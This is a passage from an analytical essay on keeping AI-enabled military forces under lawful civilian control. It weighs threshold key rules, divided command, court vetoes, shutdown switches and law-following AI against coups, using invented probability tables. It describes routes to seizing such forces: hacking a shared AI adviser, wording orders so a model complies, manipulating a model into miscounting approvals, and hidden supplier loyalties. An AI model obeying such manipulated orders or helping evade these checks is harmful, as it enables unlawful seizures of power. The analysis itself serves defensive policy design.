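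The present chief, Asim Munir, is a field marshal. Parliament can now remove a field marshal only by the procedure for impeaching the president, which takes two thirds of both houses, whereas a simple majority of the lower house can remove a prime minister. Field marshals also share the president's lifelong immunity from criminal proceedings. These provisions raise b in an unusually literal way.

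Parliament passed two further laws in a single day, 20 August 2026. The government had introduced them through a supplementary agenda, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026), and the opposition boycotted the vote in the National Assembly. One law gave Munir operational command of the army, navy and air force, Mathrubhumi reported. The other, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), replaced the abolished chairman of the joint chiefs with the army chief throughout the law on nuclear command, effective from November 2025.

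Some of this has an ordinary military justification. Many countries have one officer above all three services, and the 2025 army law describes the new post as coordinating them. But such an officer does not normally also lead the largest service, recommend who runs the nuclear forces and have immunity for life. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) argues that the amendment formalises a mixture of civilian and military rule that had existed since 2018. Andreopoulos's *For Pakistan’s army, with greater power comes greater impunity* (November 2026) calls the changes one of the most sweeping expansions of military power in the country's recent history.

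No decision blocked by Munir's new powers is yet publicly known, and a successful veto might never produce a public refusal. Pakistan's arrangement is still the closest of the three to control over an AI-enabled force, because it determines who holds a control point. A prime minister who may appoint only the army chief's nominee keeps formal authority over the appointment but cannot choose who fills the post. The same wording could be used for the appointment of a drone fleet's commander.

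### Refusing an order and vetoing a policy

Colonel Kim and the Turkish commanders of 1997 all stood in the way of an elected leader. Kim objected to a single flight when he refused to clear the helicopters into Seoul, and an explanation of its purpose could have settled the matter. The commanders decided for themselves what counted as a danger to the state. They objected to the direction of Erbakan's whole government and would have objected to the next one with the same aims.

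An officer who refuses an unlawful order stops one act, and the government can still pursue its policy by lawful means. The refusal rests on law, so it ends if a court finds the order lawful. A military veto prevents the government from setting its own policy on a subject, such as religious schools or the control of a spy agency, and continues whatever judges or voters decide.

A legal objection is also suspect if the officer will withdraw it in exchange for a concession, since a concession such as a larger defence budget cannot make an unlawful order lawful. If a general approves a deployment as soon as ministers drop an audit of military contracts, the legal objection was probably a pretext.

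The difficult cases are orders that appear lawful, which Maurer discusses. He distinguishes between dissenting from such an order, disobeying it, and openly defying it, and considers defiance the most serious. The courts can deal with a single refusal, whether it turns out to be right or wrong, but officers who refuse every domestic deployment have set policy, even if they had a respectable reason each time.

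AI-enabled forces would make this line harder to see, because gatekeepers could give technical reasons. Suppose a general opposes a ceasefire that drones are supposed to monitor. The general could report that the drones' software had failed its tests, or that an update needed another three months of checks, without ever confronting the prime minister. Few ministers could tell whether the report was honest. Many such reports would be honest, because AI systems do fail tests and an officer who approves an unreliable weapon puts lives at risk. Suspicion would be reasonable only if the failures kept affecting missions the army disliked, or cleared up once the government changed its mind.

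### Armies as guardians of the constitution

Some people think a military veto can be good. The best argument for it starts from a weakness in the narrow duty to refuse unlawful orders. A ruler with a majority in parliament can take over the courts, the election authority and the press through a series of laws, so officers may never receive a clearly illegal order. Judges and legislators command no troops, so on this view a constitution needs a guardian that has force of its own and does not depend on the ruling party.

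The legal scholar Ozan Varol argued in *The Democratic Coup d'État* (2012) that some coups against authoritarian governments lead to free elections. His examples are Turkey in 1960, Portugal in 1974 and Egypt in 2011. Portugal is by far the strongest example. Junior officers overthrew a decades-old dictatorship, and the country held a free election a year later. The 1976 constitution gave a council of officers the power to strike down laws as unconstitutional. In 1982 parliament abolished the council and transferred that power to a court, and the army accepted the change.

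The other two cases turned out worse. Turkey's officers handed power back in 1961, after a trial that ended with the execution of the prime minister they had overthrown. They forced out another government in 1971, seized power in 1980 and pushed Erbakan out in 1997. Each time they claimed to be protecting the republic. In Egypt, the generals who had let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 soon proposed principles for the new constitution. Svolik describes a draft that would have let their council alone handle the armed forces' affairs, including the budget. The council would also have approved any law that concerned the armed forces and protected the country's "constitutional legitimacy". In 2013 the army overthrew Mohamed Morsi, who had been elected president a year earlier, and the general who led the coup became president in 2014.

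The Egyptian draft shows the main problem with military guardianship, which is that the officers decide what needs protecting. The generals' document covered both the constitution's legitimacy and their own budget. They may sincerely have seen little difference between the two, since officers who believe only the army can save the country will naturally think that harm to the army endangers the country. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the political scientist Eric Nordlinger's judgement that the great majority of coups serve the military's own interests at least in part.

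Defenders of guardianship can answer that Turkey's civilians removed the army's veto and then got a president with far fewer limits on his power. The army had been one of those limits, but its veto had also led a large part of the public to see it as an enemy of elected government. This made it easier for Erdoğan to present his own expansion of power as a defence of democracy. It is impossible to know whether Turkey would be freer today if the council had kept its powers, but the generals' record over the decades when they had them gives little reason to think so.

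Portugal's officers gave up their political role under conditions that might not exist with an autonomous force. They depended on conscripts, many of whom shared the public's wish for civilian government. The officers had also split into factions that nearly fought each other in 1975, and the country was applying to join the European Community, which admitted only democracies. Generals who controlled machines would still have to worry about foreign pressure and each other, but much less about whether their soldiers wanted them to give up power.

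## Ways of dividing control among officers, civilians and courts

Limits on generals who command machines have to come largely from the machines' controls. A threshold rule, for example, requires k of n key holders to approve an order. A missile crew's two launch keys are about the smallest example of such a rule.

### How many keys an order should need

If activating the force requires approval from k of n holders, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing, because too few are left to approve. With five holders and a threshold of three, any three holders can activate the force and any three can block it. Raising the threshold to five means a plotter needs all five holders, but it also gives each holder a veto.

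The table shows this for five holders who decide independently. In this invented example, each holder has a 0.3 probability of refusing an unlawful order, a 0.05 probability of wrongly refusing a lawful one, and a 0.1 probability of being willing to join a coup.

| Approvals needed | Holders needed to block | Chance of blocking an unlawful order | Chance of blocking a lawful order | Chance that enough holders would join a coup |
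|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 83% | 23% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 47% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 3% | 0.003% | 8% |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.2% | Almost nil | 41% |

When all five must approve, an unlawful order succeeds only if nobody refuses, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or 17%. But nearly a quarter of lawful orders fail too, which no army could tolerate in a war.

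A rule that three of five key holders must approve an order hardly ever blocks a lawful one, but it is a poor check on a ruler. It stops 16% of unlawful orders, whereas a single officer with the only key would stop 30%. Each holder is more likely to obey than to refuse, and a majority of them is even more likely to obey than one holder alone.

### Why refusals come together

Real holders would not decide independently. They would read the same intelligence, hear the same legal advice and answer to the same ruler.

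Suppose half of all unlawful orders are blatant and half are disguised as routine. Each holder refuses a blatant order with probability 0.55 and a disguised one with probability 0.05, so the average is still 0.3. Unanimity now blocks 60% of unlawful orders instead of 83%, while the three-of-five rule blocks 30% instead of 16%. Blatant orders make up nearly all of the unlawful orders that the three-of-five rule blocks and about four in five of those that unanimity blocks. A disguised order gets past all five holders 77% of the time, as often as a lawful one, because the holders cannot tell the two apart.

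AI could make the holders' errors even more alike. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its rivals. A few senior officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has the military's support and has already succeeded. Five key holders who all consulted that adviser would be closer to one independent check than to five. Using advisers from different developers would help. A rule that each holder decides before learning what the others have decided might also help, although some officers with doubts will refuse only once they know that a colleague has.

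A ruler who appoints the holders can deliberately choose people who are alike. If the ruler replaces three of the five with loyalists who refuse an unlawful order with probability 0.02, unanimity blocks 54% of unlawful orders, down from 83%. The three-of-five rule blocks only 0.6%, because the three loyalists can approve an order on their own. Under unanimity, each remaining independent holder can still veto the order, so the rule blocks 35% of unlawful orders with four loyalists and falls to 10% only when all five are loyal.

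Staggered terms would slow this down. If the ruler could replace only one holder a year, a unanimity rule would still block 76% of unlawful orders after the first year and 67% after the second. But an officer whom nobody can dismiss is well placed to bargain, as Pakistan's protections for its field marshal suggest. It would probably be safer for the legislature or judiciary to choose some of the holders from people who command no troops and appoint them for a single short term.

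### What a civilian key adds

A rule could require keys from a civilian and any three of five officers to activate the force. The officers could then not activate it without the civilian, even if all five agreed. Any three of them could still block activation by withholding their keys, so the civilian key protects against a coup but not against a military veto.

Which civilian holds the key matters a great deal. A key held by the president does not check the president, who will always consent to his or her own order. If the speaker of parliament holds it, it restrains both the president and the generals. In Seoul in 2024, the speaker of the opposition-controlled assembly would almost certainly have refused Yoon, but might also have been tempted to withhold the key in an ordinary budget dispute.

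Weakening the officers' veto requires a second route to approval. For instance, an order might need the civilian key plus either the approval of three officers or a court's certificate that the order is lawful. Officers could then delay a lawful order but not block it permanently. However, a ruler who controlled both the civilian key and the court could activate the force without any officer's consent.

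### Splitting the force or sharing its command

The most detailed published proposals come from Davidson and colleagues, who stress that they are very unsure which rules would work best. They suggest two ways to keep any one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. An army could keep its existing chain of command and put lower-level officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that a general could use a large force only by going through human subordinates. Or large groups of machines could act as one force, but only on orders that several people had approved, with more approvals for bigger changes in strategic objectives. They add that a court might have a chance to veto unlawful orders.

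Dividing the force into small groups gives each officer little power to block it. Suppose 100 captains each control 1% of the machines. A captain who refuses removes only 1% of the force, too little to extract concessions from a government. A general who needs a tenth of the force for a coup has to win over ten captains, any of whom might report the plot. But if each captain refuses an unlawful order with probability 0.3, about 70 groups will still move, probably enough to surround a parliament. Small groups therefore guard against plotters and vetoes better than they guard against a ruler whom most officers obey. The army also loses some of the benefit it wanted from automation, because it has to keep and coordinate the hundred captains.

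One measure in Congress would concentrate control by creating a new combatant command for autonomous and robotic systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The command could still divide control internally, but only if it were designed to do so.

Joint approval concentrates the power to block in the few people who hold keys, so everything in the table applies to it. It also makes blame harder to assign, because five people who each gave part of the consent could all blame one another. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six US Senate bills on military AI, including one from Senator Adam Schiff that would require a designated commander to answer for each engagement or class of engagements. A sensible compromise would hold one commander answerable for how the force fights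 and give the other keyholders a say only in whether anyone may use it.

A court veto lets judges block the use of a force but not activate it. If orders take effect unless the judges object, a ruler may need only a few hours to achieve the order's purpose before they rule. Requiring their approval first would prevent this, but could delay the country's defence. American surveillance law has a compromise for emergencies, in which the attorney general can authorise surveillance at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. A court can order officials to destroy a week's recordings, but it may be unable to reverse the effects of a week of armed drones around parliament. Judges overseeing an autonomous force would therefore have to be on call, with a deadline measured in hours.

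### Keeping autonomous weapons from firing on citizens

Davidson and colleagues also raise, more speculatively, the idea of a strict ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons would work only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and other AI systems. The human army alone would deal with a domestic rebellion.

This proposal gives ordinary soldiers the power to block. A ruler or general who wanted to use force at home would need them again, and they could hesitate as the troops in Seoul did. No other proposal restores so much of the resistance that automation removes. This one would also restore the bargaining power that Svolik describes armies having over rulers who fear crowds.

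The ban's exceptions are its weak point. Because it allows attacks on AI systems, a faction could use autonomous weapons to destroy the government's drones, then send 150 men to the palace, without violating the ban. A ruler could describe protesters as foreign fighters and feed that description to the machines. A drone that never fires can still follow lawmakers home, jam their phones or block a doorway. Davidson and colleagues expect dangerous edge cases and want many independent groups to look for them before anyone deploys the weapons. They also argue that such rules should depend on what a machine can do rather than its official purpose, since someone could quickly turn general-purpose robots into an armed force.

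Congress is considering narrower limits. Just Security reports that the Senate's defence authorization bill would prohibit the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. As described, the bill would still allow an autonomous weapon to fire inside the United States once a person had exercised the required judgment. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include strong guardrails in the final act. The two chambers usually vote on a compromise text in December or January.

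### Several suppliers and a shutdown switch

To guard against secret loyalties, Davidson and colleagues want several companies to supply autonomous weapons, so that one company's hidden control over its own machines would not be enough for a coup. They add that this safeguard fails if all the companies design their weapons with AI from the same developer, so several developers would have to be involved as well.

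When several companies supply the AI, each gains some power to block, but only over the share it supplies, and the government can turn to another company if one refuses. This arrangement protects the state against a disloyal company but does little against a disloyal ruler, who can favour the most compliant supplier.

Davidson and colleagues hoped in 2025 that contracts would restrain governments too, since a government cannot alter a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Anthropic dispute has weakened that argument. The Pentagon could not rewrite the company's terms, but it replaced the company and punished it. It has also ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A supplier that has agreed to this can still object to an unlawful use, but it would have to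 show that the use was unlawful while the government's lawyers argued otherwise.

The last safeguard on their list is a remote off-switch under human control. They want it hard-coded, so that it works through fixed instructions and does not depend on a neural network generalising correctly. ARI explains that developers train modern AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and that nobody can reliably predict how such systems will behave in conditions unlike those they trained on, such as a coup.

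The Pentagon's directive already requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. That wording suits a malfunction, but machines carrying out a general's coup would be doing what their commander intends. The ability to intervene would then be useful only if someone outside the plot had it.

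Whoever holds the shutdown switch may be able to block the use of the entire force, which would also make that person a valuable accomplice in a coup. Giving switches to more people does not help. If any one of five people can shut the force down, using it effectively requires the approval of all five, even if the regulations require only three. A better design might let one holder pause the machines for an hour but require three to keep them shut down.

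The switch also depends on a working link. Engineers could reverse the default, so that machines needed a new signed permission every hour and landed when none arrived. But an enemy who jammed the link could then also ground the force.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI*, a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), proposes building the refusal into the AI itself. An AI agent in a sensitive government role would serve the people it works for only within the law. The article calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) defines the idea to cover illegal means as well as illegal orders, so a system would also have to refuse to pursue a lawful goal by unlawful methods.

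The proposal borrows from the law on agents such as employees and brokers, who must obey the law whatever their principal tells them. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), this keeps principals from profiting unfairly from harm that their agents do to others. Human officials also have a personal reason to obey the law because they can be imprisoned or sued, whereas nobody can imprison an AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI henchman would follow the law mainly to keep its principal out of trouble, so it would break the law whenever that seemed safe.

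O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems can now read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, whereas earlier scholars mostly imagined engineers translating a few legal rules into code. A system could therefore look up the relevant law, detect when it changed and consult a lawyer in a hard case. They want governments to bar AI agents from sensitive roles until someone has shown that the agents follow the law rigorously. Two of their ideas for enforcing this would suit an army: chips that won't run uncertified agents, and certified agents that won't deal with uncertified ones. A drone built this way would reject a mission plan from an uncertified planning system.

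This would preserve some capacity to refuse even if only one human were left in command. But a thousand drones that run the same model provide only one independent check, because they would all refuse an order or all obey it. Anyone who found a way to word an order so that the model complied could command them all, and Davidson and colleagues expect that military leaders could use AI to write justifications for this purpose. Models from different developers would be harder to fool all at once.

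A drone also receives only its own order, which may be as innocuous as patrolling a wall. Davidson and colleagues warn that some misuse would become visible only across many sessions, so they want people to review logs of how officials use AI. They also suggest that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. A planning system that drafted the orders for the wall, the broadcaster and the telephone exchange on the same afternoon would be more likely to detect a plot than any of the drones.

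Some harmful orders may be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that existing law may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. A soldier may be allowed to watch a public square, but ten thousand drones could follow every member of parliament around the clock without any one of them doing more than the soldier did. The paper also notes that many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to a machine.

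American policy has so far put more weight on obedience. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told the Pentagon to update its weapons directive so that AI respects operational authorities and the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). This is reasonable protection against a rogue colonel, but it would not stop an unlawful order from the top of the chain unless the directive also put the law first.

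### Who tells the machines what the law is

In a constitutional crisis, the president and parliament will both say that the law is on their side. Human soldiers have to choose whom to believe, and they don't all choose the same side. If every machine relies on the same person or institution to interpret the law, that person or institution controls the force.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the machine predict how a court would rule. This is attractive because it leaves the last word with a human institution. But many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court, so there would be little to base a prediction on. The prediction would also have to exclude the possibility of someone bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon.

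A US president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch and normally delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute could require the government's machines to reject such an interpretation. If no statute could, a single memorandum from the president's lawyers could lead the whole force to treat an order as lawful.

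Courts would be safer, but they could also become too powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one district judge changing how every law-following system reads a statute. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country, and note that Congress already uses three-judge panels for certain election cases. If one judge in ten would give an eccentric ruling, a litigant who can choose where to sue needs to find only one of them, whereas a random panel of three would have an eccentric majority less than 3% of the time. The panel could not rule within minutes, though, so somebody would still have to decide what the machines do until it ruled.

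Davidson and colleagues find no good answer either. Having machines follow what the people who wrote their rules really meant would give those people power that nobody else could see in the text, while a committee to which machines always deferred could stage a coup. An army today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of president and parliament, but a perfectly deferential machine would obey it. The machines could instead predict what the committee would say if its members were sane and acting in good faith, but that standard is harder to define. The firmest advice from Davidson and colleagues is to test the systems in advance against as many edge cases as possible, including absurd ones.

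A shorter list of forbidden acts would leave less to interpret. Machines could refuse any order that would keep legislators, judges or election officials from their work, which is the test officers can draw from the Yoon verdict. This rule would miss many other crimes, but it would cover the act that most sudden takeovers require. A president's lawyers would also find it harder to argue away than a general duty to follow the law.

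### War, emergencies and lost keys

Each design has to work in a war, in a declared emergency, after an attack that kills key holders, and under a ruler who controls appointments. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Design | Wartime speed | Emergency | Loss of key holders | Capture by appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups under separate officers | Fast within a group, slow across groups | Keeps working | Costs only the dead officer's group | The ruler must replace many junior officers |
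| Joint approval | Slow, unless holders approve whole missions | Strong pressure to lower the threshold | Serious if all must approve | k loyal holders are enough |
| Court veto | Too slow for single strikes | Works if a judge is on call | Needs substitute judges | Slow where judges have long terms |
| Ban on firing at citizens | No effect abroad | Likely to be the first rule suspended | No effect | Depends on who can edit the rule |
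| Several suppliers | No effect | Hard to add one in a hurry | No effect | The ruler can choose compliant companies |
| Shutdown switch | Fails if the enemy jams the link | Useful if someone outside the plot holds it | Possibly nobody left to press it | A loyalist will not press it |
| Law-following AI | Fast | May lack reliable facts | No effect | The ruler can appoint whoever interprets the law |

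Joint approval of individual strikes would take too long. Suppose three of five key holders had to spend five minutes each on every one of the 1,000 targets that Maven ranked on the first day of the war with Iran. The reviews would take 250 hours of work, but all five officers working around the clock could supply only 120 hours a day. If they hurried, their consent would mean little. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that human oversight of AI targeting already meets the formal requirement, but that incentives, political pressure and people's habit of trusting machines undermine it. Key holders would instead have to approve missions, with limits on area, time and type of target, and leave individual strikes to people further down the chain of command.

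Absent key holders are mostly a problem when all of them must agree. If each of five holders is out of reach 10% of the time, all five are available only 59% of the time, but at least three are available 99% of the time. Deputies would solve this, but a ruler could then arrest a holder or cut the holder's telephone line, as the KGB did to Gorbachev, and turn to a more cooperative deputy. One remedy is to count a dismissed or detained holder's seat as a refusal until the legislature fills it, and to let a deputy act only when someone other than the ruler confirms that the holder is dead or incapacitated.

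Emergencies usually bring waivers, so control rests with whoever can grant them. The Senate bills that Just Security compares give that power to different people. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive the rule on lethal autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", provided that the system makes no more errors than a human operator. That condition concerns accuracy, but an accurate weapon can still be used to carry out an unlawful order. The bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed exempts certain weapons only if Congress has been told about them and does not object, so legislators can block an exemption. The Senate's defense bill adopts Slotkin's prohibitions without the waiver.

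### A high threshold at home and a low one against attack

No single threshold suits every use of an autonomous force. Suppose one order in a thousand abroad is unlawful. With the numbers in the first table, a unanimity rule would then block about 226 lawful orders for every unlawful order issued. If one order in ten for armed deployment at home is unlawful, the same rule would block about two lawful orders for every unlawful one. Governments also have more time at home, where they can usually send police or soldiers while the key holders deliberate.

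A scheme along these lines might look like this:

| Use | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down incoming missiles and drones | One officer, or standing approval | There are only seconds to decide, and interceptors are of little use against a crowd |
| Strikes abroad | The civilian leader and three of five holders, for a whole mission | A wrongful refusal can lose a battle |
| Armed deployment at home | The civilian leader, four of five holders and a judge, for 48 hours unless parliament renews it | The danger of a takeover is greatest, and there is usually time |
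| Changing whose orders the machines accept | The civilian leader, all five holders and a judge, after a public waiting period | It is rarely urgent, and it opens every other lock |

If the judge refuses orders independently and as often as an officer does, the rule for deployment at home blocks 63% of unlawful orders and 7% of lawful ones. It would do worse against a disguised order or a captured panel. It still performs much better than a three-of-five rule. A lawful government whose order was wrongly refused would lose some time but could still send human forces.

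The rule for changing the list of commanders deserves the most protection, though it would probably attract little attention. If two technicians can edit the list, someone who wants control of the force doesn't have to persuade the key holders. The software that counts the approvals needs the same protection. Wei and Shu argue that a model's output should never be able to trigger force directly, and that the surrounding system has to enforce this. By the same reasoning, a separate, simpler device should count the approvals, because someone might manipulate a language model into counting three as five.

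Having different rules for different uses also gives people a reason to misdescribe the use. A ruler who needs five consents to act against a protest but only one to act against an invasion will be inclined to claim that an invasion is under way. A machine's physical limits are harder to fake than a description of its use, so the low threshold is safest for machines that can do only one job, such as interceptors that cannot hit a person on the ground.

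Lawmakers have begun to sort military AI by use, though mainly with other dangers in mind. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill sets stricter rules for "high-consequence decisions", which include nuclear targeting, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). The Senate's defence bill would sort military AI into two tiers according to the human judgment needed to protect the department's own personnel and civilians from harm, Just Security reports. Unarmed drones that sealed off the Capitol without hurting anyone might fall into the lower tier.
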